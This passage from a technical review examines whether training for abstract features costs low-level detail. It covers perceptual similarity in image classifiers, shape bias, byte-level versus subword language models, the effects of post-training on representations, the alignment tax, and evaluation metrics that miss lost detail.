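Kumar and colleagues trained their networks on images of the same small size as the BAPPS patches. ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of ImageNet images correctly and had a perceptual score of 68.5. EfficientNet-B5, a newer design, classified 66.3% correctly and had a perceptual score of 67.2. EfficientNet-B5 is 14.3 points more accurate, but ResNet-18's perceptual score is 1.3 points higher, so neither Pareto-dominates the other, and both would be on the frontier if they were the only two networks. A network with 66.3% accuracy and a perceptual score of 68.5 would dominate both.

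The researchers then trained much shallower ResNets, with as few as two layers. ResNet-6 had a perceptual score of 69.1, higher than any standard network, but networks with fewer than six layers did worse on both perceptual score and accuracy. ResNet-3 had about the same perceptual score as ResNet-200 but was 45 points less accurate. The perceptual score therefore rises with accuracy up to a peak and then falls, with a correlation of −0.84 beyond the peak.

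The same hump appeared when Kumar and colleagues varied one setting at a time in five networks. The table shows each network's standard score and how much it changed at the best value of each of three settings. One of these settings, weight decay, is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

| Network | Standard score | Fewer training steps | Different weight decay | Narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
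| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | +1.9 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Nearly all of these gains came with lower accuracy. The larger ResNets had their best perceptual scores within the first few passes through the data, when they classified only 15–25% of images correctly. Later, each time the training schedule lowered the learning rate, their accuracy jumped and their perceptual scores dropped.

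Two other settings didn't follow the pattern. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered both accuracy and the perceptual score. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, lowered the perceptual scores of the two larger ResNets without raising their accuracy.

### Explanations that failed

Kumar and colleagues tested whether better classifiers have lower perceptual scores because they have learned to ignore distortions, and the results did not support this explanation. A good classifier should respond to a blurred dog in much the same way as a sharp one. Using the trials on which all the people agreed, they measured how much farther each network placed the worse copy from the original than the better one. Ignoring distortions should shrink this gap, but networks with lower perceptual scores did not have smaller gaps. In ResNet-200,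 the gap stayed roughly constant during training while the score fell.

If training had erased the visible differences between the patches, the gap should have shrunk. The later features still responded to distortions, but their ranking of those distortions matched human rankings less closely. A lower perceptual score therefore doesn't show that the network has lost detail.

Averaging over layers does not seem to hide human-like features in the early layers of good classifiers. When Kumar and colleagues scored each layer separately, the third of four stages did best at every network depth they tested, and deeper networks did worse even at that stage. Late features generally scored better than early ones, the opposite of what one would expect if perceptual similarity depended on edges and colours in the first layers.

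They also tried two distance functions that compare whole patches instead of comparing them position by position. Both raised the scores, and an early-stopped ResNet-6 reached 70.2, as high as an AlexNet trained directly on BAPPS judgments. But the hump remained. When they trained a linear layer on the human judgments, the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 fell from 1.5 points to 0.8, so about half of that gap came from how the standard distance weighted the features.

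Reliance on fine patterns didn't explain the fall either. ResNet-6 relied more on high spatial frequencies, the rapid changes in brightness that make up fine texture, than ResNet-200 did, yet it had the higher perceptual score. Training on fewer classes narrowed the gap between the two networks but didn't close it. Removing skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, didn't change the pattern.

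Only one experiment closely matched the argument from invariance. Adding random noise to the training images greatly lowered the score on the part of BAPPS that includes noise. The researchers had trained the network to ignore the noise that people were judging.

### Do other human judgments show the same pattern?

*The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023) repeated the comparison with 26 existing classifiers and five kinds of behavioural data. People rated how similar two photographs looked, how similar two named objects look, and how typical a photograph was of its category. The other two kinds of data were response times. In one task, people saw two pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical, which takes longer when the pictures are alike. In the other, they judged whether a second picture was real or scrambled, which is quicker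 after a similar picture.

Models of medium accuracy tended to do best. A layer of GoogLeNet, a 2015 model with 66.3% accuracy, had the best average rank across the five datasets. The layer's similarities correlated at 0.774 with the ratings of photographs. The runner-up, DarkNet-19, was 74.0% accurate, and DarkNet-53, at 76.5%, predicted typicality best. This is stronger evidence for a lack of improvement with higher accuracy than for a steady decline. The response times add little, since no layer's correlation with them was stronger than 0.231.

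These judgments also concern a different kind of similarity from those in BAPPS, which compares damaged copies of one patch. Günther and colleagues mostly compared pictures of different things. They speculate that classifiers learn to separate very similar classes, such as two species of salamander, because training penalises that confusion as much as mistaking a salamander for a toaster. If so, greater accuracy makes models worse at capturing broad similarity between objects, which is itself abstract, and the result is not evidence that abstraction reduces low-level detail.

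*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* returns to distortions, using a large public collection of transformers trained for classification. The human data came from TID2013, which applies 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths to each of 25 images and provides the average human quality rating for each distorted image. The researchers measured the distance between each network's outputs for the original and distorted images, then correlated those distances with the ratings.

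Larger models agreed less with people. Training on 13 million different images instead of 1.3 million made little difference when the total number of images processed stayed the same. Showing a model the same images more often lowered agreement, especially in the 24-layer models. Stronger augmentation (larger random changes to the training images) lowered agreement in models of every size. Regularisation methods such as dropout, which limit how closely a network fits its training data, also lowered agreement, particularly in models trained for a long time.

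The researchers describe the effect of repeated images as overfitting. That doesn't fit well with their regularisation result, since regularisation normally reduces overfitting but here lowered agreement further. The argument from invariance could explain the effect of augmentation. However, the study used only the encoder's output and one distance function, so it can't show whether inner layers or patch tokens kept the visible differences.

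Results for models trained without class labels are less discouraging. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) tested how large pretrained models respond to contrast, including faint patterns and patterns partly hidden by others. Many models differed from people, but DINO, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP shared some traits of human vision, with DINOv2 the closest match. DINOv2 is also among the strongest semantic encoders, so good abstract features don't rule out human-like sensitivity to contrast.

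### Nine qualities that mostly improve together

Hesse and colleagues scored 326 models on nine qualities: accuracy, the three kinds of robustness, calibration error, class balance, object focus, shape bias and number of parameters. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. Class balance is high if a model does about equally well on every class, and object focus is high if changing the background rarely changes the answer. Shape bias is the share of decisions based on an object's outline instead of its texture.

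More training data improved most of these qualities. Training transformers on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, raised their average accuracy from 0.81 to 0.84, corruption robustness from 0.69 to 0.75 and robustness to distribution shift from 0.61 to 0.69. Self-supervised training, which needs no labels, also improved most qualities when all of a model's weights were then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

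Adversarial training on attacked images had mixed effects. The table compares averages for 11 models with and without it.

| Quality | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Robustness to distribution shift | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 |

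The changes in accuracy, adversarial robustness and shape bias are clear. The evidence for the change in class balance is weaker, and the small changes in the other two kinds of robustness were not statistically significant. The rise under distribution shift is also misleading, because the scores are relative to clean accuracy. Multiplying the average score by the average clean accuracy gives about 49% of shifted images classified correctly with standard training ($0.60\times0.82$) and 47% with adversarial training ($0.63\times0.74$).

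Another recipe, which combined 600 passes over the training data with a modern set of techniques, produced a sharper trade-off. It raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47 but cut corruption robustness from 0.50 to 0.06. These trade-offs are between kinds of robustness, though, and both scores are higher when a model gives the same answer after low-level detail changes.

Across all 326 models, accuracy correlated positively with adversarial robustness, robustness to distribution shift, class balance, object focus and shape bias, and negatively with calibration error. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the nine qualities they compared have only a few tradeoffs between them. None of the nine is a measure of fine perceptual detail, so this conclusion doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues.

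Some correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Across all models, adversarial robustness did not correlate significantly with the other two kinds of robustness. The correlation was positive among transformers but negative among convolutional networks, the older type of image network that includes ResNets. The negative correlation appeared only in those trained on the smaller ImageNet.

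### Shape bias and texture

Of the nine qualities, shape bias looks most like a test of abstraction against detail. The test uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape}+\text{answers matching the texture}}.$$

People score about 0.96 on shape bias. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.45 between shape bias and accuracy across 624 models. The correlation was 0.78 within one family of networks and not significant among vision transformers.

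They also estimated how much of each network's second-to-last layer represents shape and how much represents texture. The two amounts correlated at −0.91, which they interpret as networks discarding texture in favour of shape. But part of this result comes from the formula. For each factor $f$, they measured $\rho_f$, how similarly the neurons respond to two images that share that factor, and then converted it into a share of the layer:

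$$\text{share}_f=\frac{e^{\rho_f}}{e^{\rho_{\text{shape}}}+e^{\rho_{\text{texture}}}+e^{1}}.$$

The last term stands for everything else. The shares must sum to 1, so a rise in the texture share lowers the shape share even if the response to shape hasn't changed. If $\rho_{\text{shape}}$ and $\rho_{\text{texture}}$ varied independently and equally across models, the shares would still correlate at about −0.6. The observed correlation of −0.91 is stronger, so there may be some real competition, but much less than the figure suggests.

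Shape bias can also change while the network's weights stay the same. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images before giving them to a large CLIP model. Its shape bias rose steadily from 0.60 as the blur got stronger, because blurring removes texture from the input. The measure also ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture, so a model that answered ten images by shape and matched neither cue on the other 1,190 would have a perfect shape bias.

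Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the forced choice between shape and texture by removing shape, texture or colour from images and measuring how much performance fell. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training and architectures reduce this reliance. A network that classifies images by shape may still represent texture, just as a person who sees a cat with elephant skin and calls it a cat can still see the skin.

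### What a frontier through existing models can establish

A frontier shows only the scores achieved so far, not the limit of what is possible, and it can't explain why two models differ. EfficientNet-B5 and ResNet-18 have different architectures and sizes. The standard EfficientNet recipe also used label smoothing, which the ResNet recipe did not, and its full training schedule processed almost four times as many images. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, longer training lowered the perceptual scores of ResNets, so the gap between the two models may have little to do with how well they recognise objects.

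A model's score also depends on how its features are read out. For ResNets, Kumar and colleagues compared feature maps from four stages, which keep a spatial layout. For vision transformers, they used only the class token from each layer and left out the patch tokens, where local detail is most likely to survive. When they averaged ResNet-6's features over the patch before comparing them, its score rose from 69.1 to 69.7 with no change in accuracy, an increase almost half as large as the gap between ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B5.

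Comparisons with the brain give a more extreme example. Several studies reported that untrained networks match activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, as well as or better than trained ones. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) traced one such advantage to how the data were normalised. In one dataset, the untrained network was ahead by 0.116 in all eight people when the analysis left in a response pattern common to every image. It was ahead in none of the other 27 analyses. After Leutenegger removed the effect of overall response strength, it was behind by 0.009. When a regression model predicted the brain responses from the networks' features, the trained network was ahead throughout.

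The narrow range of perceptual scores also makes small differences hard to interpret. Nearly all of Kumar and colleagues' networks scored between 65 and 70. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B5 differ by 1.3 points in perceptual score and 14.3 points in accuracy, but 1.3 points is more than a quarter of the gap in perceptual score between an untrained network and AlexNet. The two measures have no common unit, so we can't say which difference is larger. BAPPS also has only five judgments per test trial, compared with up to 40 in another dataset, PieAPP, and *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that this leaves more uncertainty about what people in general would choose. This noise affects all the networks, so it is unlikely to have created the hump.

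Occasionally researchers can calculate a frontier that really is a limit. Wolff and colleagues did so for a benchmark that rewards both accuracy and making the same mistakes as people. The second measure, error consistency, is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen by chance given their accuracies. If the person is right 80% of the time and the model always, then $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.8 and $\kappa$ is 0. No training recipe can escape this conflict, because it follows from the definitions. Nobody has derived a comparable limit for accuracy and the perceptual score.

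### What controlled sweeps add

Kumar and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which avoids most of the confounding. They found that, with their recipes, training a ResNet for longer makes it more accurate but makes its judgments of distortions less like people's. This doesn't show that the gain in accuracy caused the loss of similarity, since longer training changes much else about a network.

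Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the training objective itself. They used a network whose outputs both classify an image and estimate how probable the image is, and trained it to maximise

$$\alpha\,\frac{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_D\rVert}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_G\rVert}\,\mathcal{L}_G+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_D$ rewards correct labels and $\mathcal{L}_G$ rewards giving real images a high probability, a probability that depends on the whole input. The fraction keeps the two influences on a similar scale. The network learns only to classify at $\alpha=0$ and only to model images at $\alpha=1$. The architecture, size and data stayed the same across 11 values of $\alpha$.

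Agreement with people peaked at about $\alpha=0.6$ on BAPPS and at 0.5 on judgments of how glossy a surface looks. In an earlier comparison, a generative model predicted gloss judgments better than a classifier, but the two had different architectures. In the controlled comparison, the pure classifier did better than the pure generative model, and a mixture did better than both.

Adding classification to a generative model increased agreement with people on these tests, up to a point, which suggests that classification does not always displace the low-level information people use. However, the BAPPS networks worked on the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder instead of on pixels, so they could not use any detail that the autoencoder had already dropped.

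The evidence therefore supports a tradeoff in some measures, but not a systematic one between abstraction and detail. The decline in agreement with people about distortions is well established for networks trained on class labels. Kumar and colleagues found it in several architectures, at higher image resolutions, and on TID2013 as well as BAPPS, and the 2025 study found it in a much larger collection of transformers. But these results cover only one aspect of low-level vision and one way of learning abstract features. To find out whether the tradeoff extends further, researchers would need to run similar sweeps on semantic encoders trained in other ways, and test whether probes on the patch tokens can still recover colour, texture and position as the perceptual score falls.

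## Does the same tradeoff appear in language models?

In image encoders, low-level detail enters at the first layer and may become harder to recover in later layers. Most language models lack direct access to spelling, the lowest-level detail in text, even at the first layer, because a tokenizer cuts the text into subwords (words or pieces of words) and gives the model only a number for each one. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls byte-pair encoding (BPE) the de facto standard method. BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large collection of text. It then applies the same merges in the same order to new text.

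Suppose the rules are s+t, i+n, in+g, st+r and str+ing. The word "strings" then goes through these steps:

| Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|
| none | s t r i n g s |
| s+t | st r i n g s |
| i+n | st r in g s |
| in+g | st r ing s |
| st+r | str ing s |
| str+ing | string s |

The model receives two numbers, perhaps 914 for "string" and 82 for "s", and looks up a learned vector, or embedding, for each. The number 914 does not encode the letters in "string". The tokenizer can turn 914 back into "string", so no information is lost, but the model has to learn each token's spelling from its training text.

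### How models learn to spell

Language models learn to spell, but they don't store spelling mainly in their embeddings. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models of about 7 billion parameters a few examples and asked them to spell single tokens. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of tokens entirely correctly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%. The researchers then trained small nonlinear probes to predict each of a token's first five letters from its embedding alone, and tested them on tokens not used in training. For the three models with larger vocabularies, the probes predicted the first letter correctly more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. Linear probes could not extract the letters at all.

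The spelling probes' accuracy in reading letters dipped in the middle layers, rose sharply at what Hiraoka and Inui call the "breakthrough" layer, and was nearly perfect by the end. In LLaMA3-8B, the breakthrough came a little less than halfway through the network. SigLIP 2 showed nearly the opposite pattern for pixel detail. But the spelling probes read the state from which the model was about to produce the next letter, so the late layers were preparing the same letter that the probes were tested on. The model's weights can supply a spelling once the embedding has identified the token.

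In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) investigated where this knowledge comes from. They trained small language models on altered text, then tested whether a probe could tell from a token's embedding if the token contains a given letter. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
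| Each token replaced by its own fixed random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random each time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The second version keeps the grammar and meaning of sentences but breaks the link between a word's form and its meaning. Accuracy fell by 12.9 points with BPE, so the models had been using that link to learn which letters a token contains. For example, a token that behaves like an adverb probably contains an "l" and a "y". Here the abstract feature helps with the low-level one, just as recognising a dog helps a network tell that a photograph is upside down.

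More surprisingly, the models still learned something about letters from complete gibberish. Sato and Sasano trace this to the merge rules. If n+g came before i+n in the example above, "strings" would end up as "str", "i", "ng" and "s". The letters at the edges of tokens therefore partly determine which tokens tend to follow each other. Replacing the tokens at random removed these patterns, and accuracy fell to 50.1%.

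### Does access to letters cost anything?

Byte-level models read text as bytes instead of tokens, with one byte for each ordinary English letter. If access to low-level detail weakens abstract features, these models should be better than token-based models at spelling but worse at tasks that need knowledge or reasoning.

The newest matched comparison seems to fit that prediction. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained one byte model and one BPE model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. They measured how well each model predicts text in bits per byte,

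$$\text{BPB}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is a byte or a token, depending on the model, and $N$ is the number of bytes in the text. Lower is better. The BPE model scored 0.916 and the byte model 0.963.

| Test | Byte model | BPE model |
|---|---|---|
| Character tasks, after fine-tuning | 53.7% | 40.0% |
| Character tasks, from examples only | 20.8% | 17.8% |
| Recall of facts | 7.0% | 16.5% |
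| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 58.9% | 61.4% |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 23.6% | 24.0% |

The differences in the second and last rows are not statistically significant. The gap on facts is significant, but it comes from a test of 200 questions, of which the byte model answered 14 correctly and the BPE model 33.

This is weak evidence for a general tradeoff. Maliyawala and Lisal trained each model once, at one size, and initialised the embeddings differently. The byte model's disadvantage in bits per byte also shrank from 0.113 after 2 billion bytes to 0.048 after 10 billion. The model compresses every four bytes into one vector before the main layers, regardless of word boundaries, so its weakness with facts could come from badly placed chunks rather than access to letters.

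Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, avoided such chunks for most of training and compared models from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, the byte model scored 99.9% on CUTE, a test of spelling and word manipulation, compared with 80.8% for the subword model. Both were fine-tuned on similar tasks, so these scores don't show how well either would do without that training. The byte models also did better on a set of 21 standard text tasks, with no sign of a loss at higher levels.

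However, the byte models did more computation per parameter, because a byte model processes about four times as many positions for the same text. They also used two training aids that the subword models lacked. At equal training compute, the subword models predicted text better. When Wang and colleagues ran the subword models' layers four times over, the subword models closed most of the gap in bits per byte and passed the byte models at question answering. So handling letters seems to take extra computation, and a model with enough computation doesn't have to give up abstract performance.

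That cost may also shrink with scale. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026), byte and BPE models that predict text from left to right approached equal efficiency as training compute grew. Byte models trained by masked diffusion, which fills in hidden parts of a text, kept a larger penalty, which suggests that the training objective is partly responsible. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that disabling 75% or 90% of the BPE vocabulary, which forces the tokenizer to use smaller pieces, slightly improved predictions at the study's highest compute budget.

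Byte models can also build their own larger, word-like units, even with access to every letter. Wang and colleagues had a byte model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In its middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model used those positions repeatedly while copying. When the researchers averaged the vectors within short spans of about four bytes for 7 of the model's 28 layers, performance stayed close to normal without retraining.

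### Telling human text from AI text

After pretraining, developers teach a model more abstract distinctions, such as whether an answer is helpful or a request is harmful. This post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training or reinforcement learning then rewards better answers. If the new abstractions displace low-level detail, the model should represent less about the text it reads after post-training than before.

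Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with a fairly surface-level property, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The texts were 300 short German chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies could separate the human and AI texts well, so the texts did contain clues to who wrote them. Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, using linear probes and the models' own preference between the answers "AI" and "human".

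The measure was sensitivity, from signal detection theory:

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC}),$$

where AUC is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means the model ranks the texts the wrong way round. A general bias towards one answer doesn't affect it.

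Probes reached a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, which means they ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. They reached 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' answers were far worse. The table shows $d'$ for the answers to the same prompt before and after post-training.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
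| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average, or 0.29 when Laubrock averaged over three wordings of the prompt. OLMo 2, however, improved on the chats. OLMo 3 Think improved on the textbook summaries, but that result is doubtful because the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only about 0.30.

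To find out what had changed, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus as they processed the textbook summaries. At layer 16 of 32, swapping the states at the question and answer cue after the text changed the results, while swapping those at the text itself made almost no difference. With the base model's states at the question and answer cue, fine-tuned Apertus's score rose from −0.04 to 0.41, about the base model's level. So by the middle of the network, post-training had mainly changed how the model used its representation of the text when answering.

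The text's representation did change somewhat, though. In Apertus, the text states accounted for roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the difference in some of the lower layers, while in OLMo 2 they accounted for none at any layer. Probes trained on a base model's text states generally worked on the post-trained version too. But at the position where the answer forms, probes became less accurate on at least one set of texts in four of the six models, so some information there was lost or became harder to read.

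### When post-training helps

Laubrock also tested true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models. The answers from Apertus's base model tended to rank false statements above true ones, with a $d'$ of −0.88, but supervised fine-tuning raised its $d'$ to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. OLMo 2's rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly, though OLMo 3 later slipped slightly to 3.80.

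The models also differed in where the change arose. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed the representation of the statement itself. Copying only the statement's states into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same copying never produced more than 23%.

A further experiment showed that a little training can change a readout. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in one version added 1,994 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. That version's answers reached a $d'$ of 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with about zero when the labels were random. On the chats, $d'$ was −0.58, because the clues that identify AI-written news suggest the wrong author there. Probes could still detect the authorship of the chats about as well as before. Like the vision-language models that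 neglect visual detail they have encoded, the model had usable information that it failed to use, or used wrongly, in its answers.

This is good evidence against the idea that post-training simply erases a model's information about a text. It is less informative about fine detail, because authorship depends on patterns spread over many words. A model could preserve those patterns while losing a single typo or the order of two names.

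### Changes in features and dimensions

The method of post-training may affect how much of a model's internal representation survives. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. They did this for two Qwen models. To compare each copy with its base model, they used a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activations of both models with one shared set of features. Each feature $k$ has a vector $w_k$ for each model, and the score

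$$\frac{\lVert w_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert w_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert w_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}$$

is near 0.5 if both models use the feature, near 1 if only the tuned model does and near 0 if only the base model does.

Most features scored near 0.5 under both methods. But after supervised fine-tuning, many features scored above 0.8 and a noticeable number scored near 0, so it had added new features and abandoned old ones. Reinforcement learning did little of either. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate every step of a teacher's reasoning, whereas their reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer.

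The features were not sorted by level of abstraction, so the abandoned ones could be low-level, abstract or a mixture. A crosscoder also may not capture everything a model represents.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model's final vectors use. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

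$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 10 when variance is spread evenly over ten directions, and about 1.4 when 90% of it is in one direction and 10% in another. In Tülu 3.1, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning and preference training both raised the effective rank, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it.

This result and Shi and colleagues' can both be true, even though the method that replaced few features is the one that reduced the dimensions, because the two studies measured different things. A model can keep all its features and make a few of them much stronger, which lowers the effective rank. The studies also used different models and data.

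The rank also doesn't measure detail. When Li and colleagues deleted the ten directions with the most variance from OLMo-2-7B's vectors, its accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5%. Directions with little variance evidently held most of the information the task needed. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

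### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of general capability that can follow when developers train a model for safety or for people's preferences. In Laubrock's tests of factual statements without negation, $d'$ fell from 1.61 in the base model to 1.34 in the finished model for OLMo 3 Think, and from 1.94 to 1.77 for Qwen3. The other four models improved. These figures cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of safety or preference training.

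Shi and colleagues found a much larger loss of the same general kind, although training on mathematics caused it. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Science (SciQ) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

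Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on all eight of the researchers' tests, for both Qwen models, so it moved the Pareto frontier outwards. Much of the apparent price of better mathematics came from the training method. The experiment doesn't show whether the same change would reduce a tax from safety training, where developers have to balance several goals. A common approach is to maximise a weighted sum of rewards, such as

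$$w\,R_{\text{helpful}}+(1-w)\,R_{\text{harmless}},$$

and vary $w$ to trace a frontier.

Even a well-measured alignment tax would be weak evidence for a tradeoff between abstraction and detail. Researchers measure the tax by comparing scores on tasks, and tasks in common sense, science and mathematics all depend heavily on abstract features. A lower score might mean that one abstract skill has displaced another, or that the model still represents something but has stopped using it.

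Shi and colleagues' work contains a hint of the latter kind of problem in a base model. They took science questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly after it. When they strengthened just 16 features in the base model, it answered 56% of those questions correctly.

### An experiment to connect scores with levels

To connect the tax with levels of representation, researchers could train several copies of one base model with the loss

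$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neutral}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}},$$

using the same amount of data and computation for each value of $w$. The neutral examples would teach the same answer format without any judgment of harm. Otherwise, a change caused by learning the format could look like a cost of safety training.

At each value of $w$, the researchers would train probes on the model's states for the text, before any question about it is asked. Some probes would test whether a request is harmful. Others would test low-level details, using pairs of texts that differ only in one detail, such as a letter, a capital or the order of two names. The researchers would then ask the model about the same details and run the usual tests of general capability.

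Suppose the capability scores fall as $w$ rises. If the low-level probes also get worse, even with flexible probes and plenty of training examples, and the tasks that suffer most are those that need the missing details, the tax would seem to be a real effect of abstraction. If the probes do as well as before but the answers get worse, the researchers could copy the base model's states for the question into the safety-trained model, as Laubrock did. If the answers then recovered, the problem would be in the readout. If the model still represents and reports the details correctly, the tax must come from something else, such as the loss of another abstract skill.

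Repeating the experiment with a byte-level model, which receives letters directly, would help to interpret any loss of spelling ability. A subword model has to reconstruct letters from its weights, so post-training could damage its knowledge of spelling without affecting how well it retains its input.

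## Would standard evaluations notice the cost?

A model can lose low-level detail without its published scores falling. The test's labels may not depend on the detail, gains elsewhere may offset the loss in an average score, or a generative decoder may replace the missing detail with plausible invented detail.

### Two windows, one label

Suppose a photograph shows a building with two windows, one with blue shutters and one with white, and the annotators of a segmentation dataset have labelled the whole front "building". The usual segmentation score is

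$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|},$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels that the model calls "building" and $T$ is the set that the annotators did. Both windows and the wall between them lie inside $T$, so a model can score 100% even if it has identical vectors for all of them. Losing the difference between the windows might even raise the score, because a simple classifier can more easily give similar patches the same label.

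Weng and colleagues show real examples of this. They chose a patch in a photograph of a building and mapped how similar the other patches were to it. In ViT-B trained without patch prediction, the map highlighted structures such as windows. Adding patch prediction improved this model's segmentation scores, but high similarity then spread across the building. In videos, the model trained with patch prediction was also more likely to mix up two overlapping dogs, which share a category label.

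Averaging scores across tasks can hide a loss of detail even when the labels record that detail. If a change in training raises classification by 4 points and segmentation by 3 but lowers colour recognition by 5, the average still rises by about 0.7 points.

### Decoders that fill the gap

*Semantic Detour Flow* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared image generators trained on ImageNet. A representation autoencoder (RAE) had the best FID, 1.13. But when the same kind of decoder reconstructed existing images, it reached a PSNR of only about 18 dB and lost small text, facial details and fine texture.

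Both results are possible because FID compares whole collections of images:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of a classifier's features over the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the same for the generated ones. Researchers also apply the formula to reconstructions and call the result rFID. The formula doesn't compare each reconstruction with its original, so shuffling the reconstructions doesn't change rFID. A decoder that replaces the words on a shop sign with other plausible lettering may barely change rFID.

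*HalluGen* (2025) deliberately produces such errors to test methods that restore images from incomplete measurements. It steers a generative model away from the true image while keeping the output consistent with the measurements, and the results contain "plausible yet incorrect structures".

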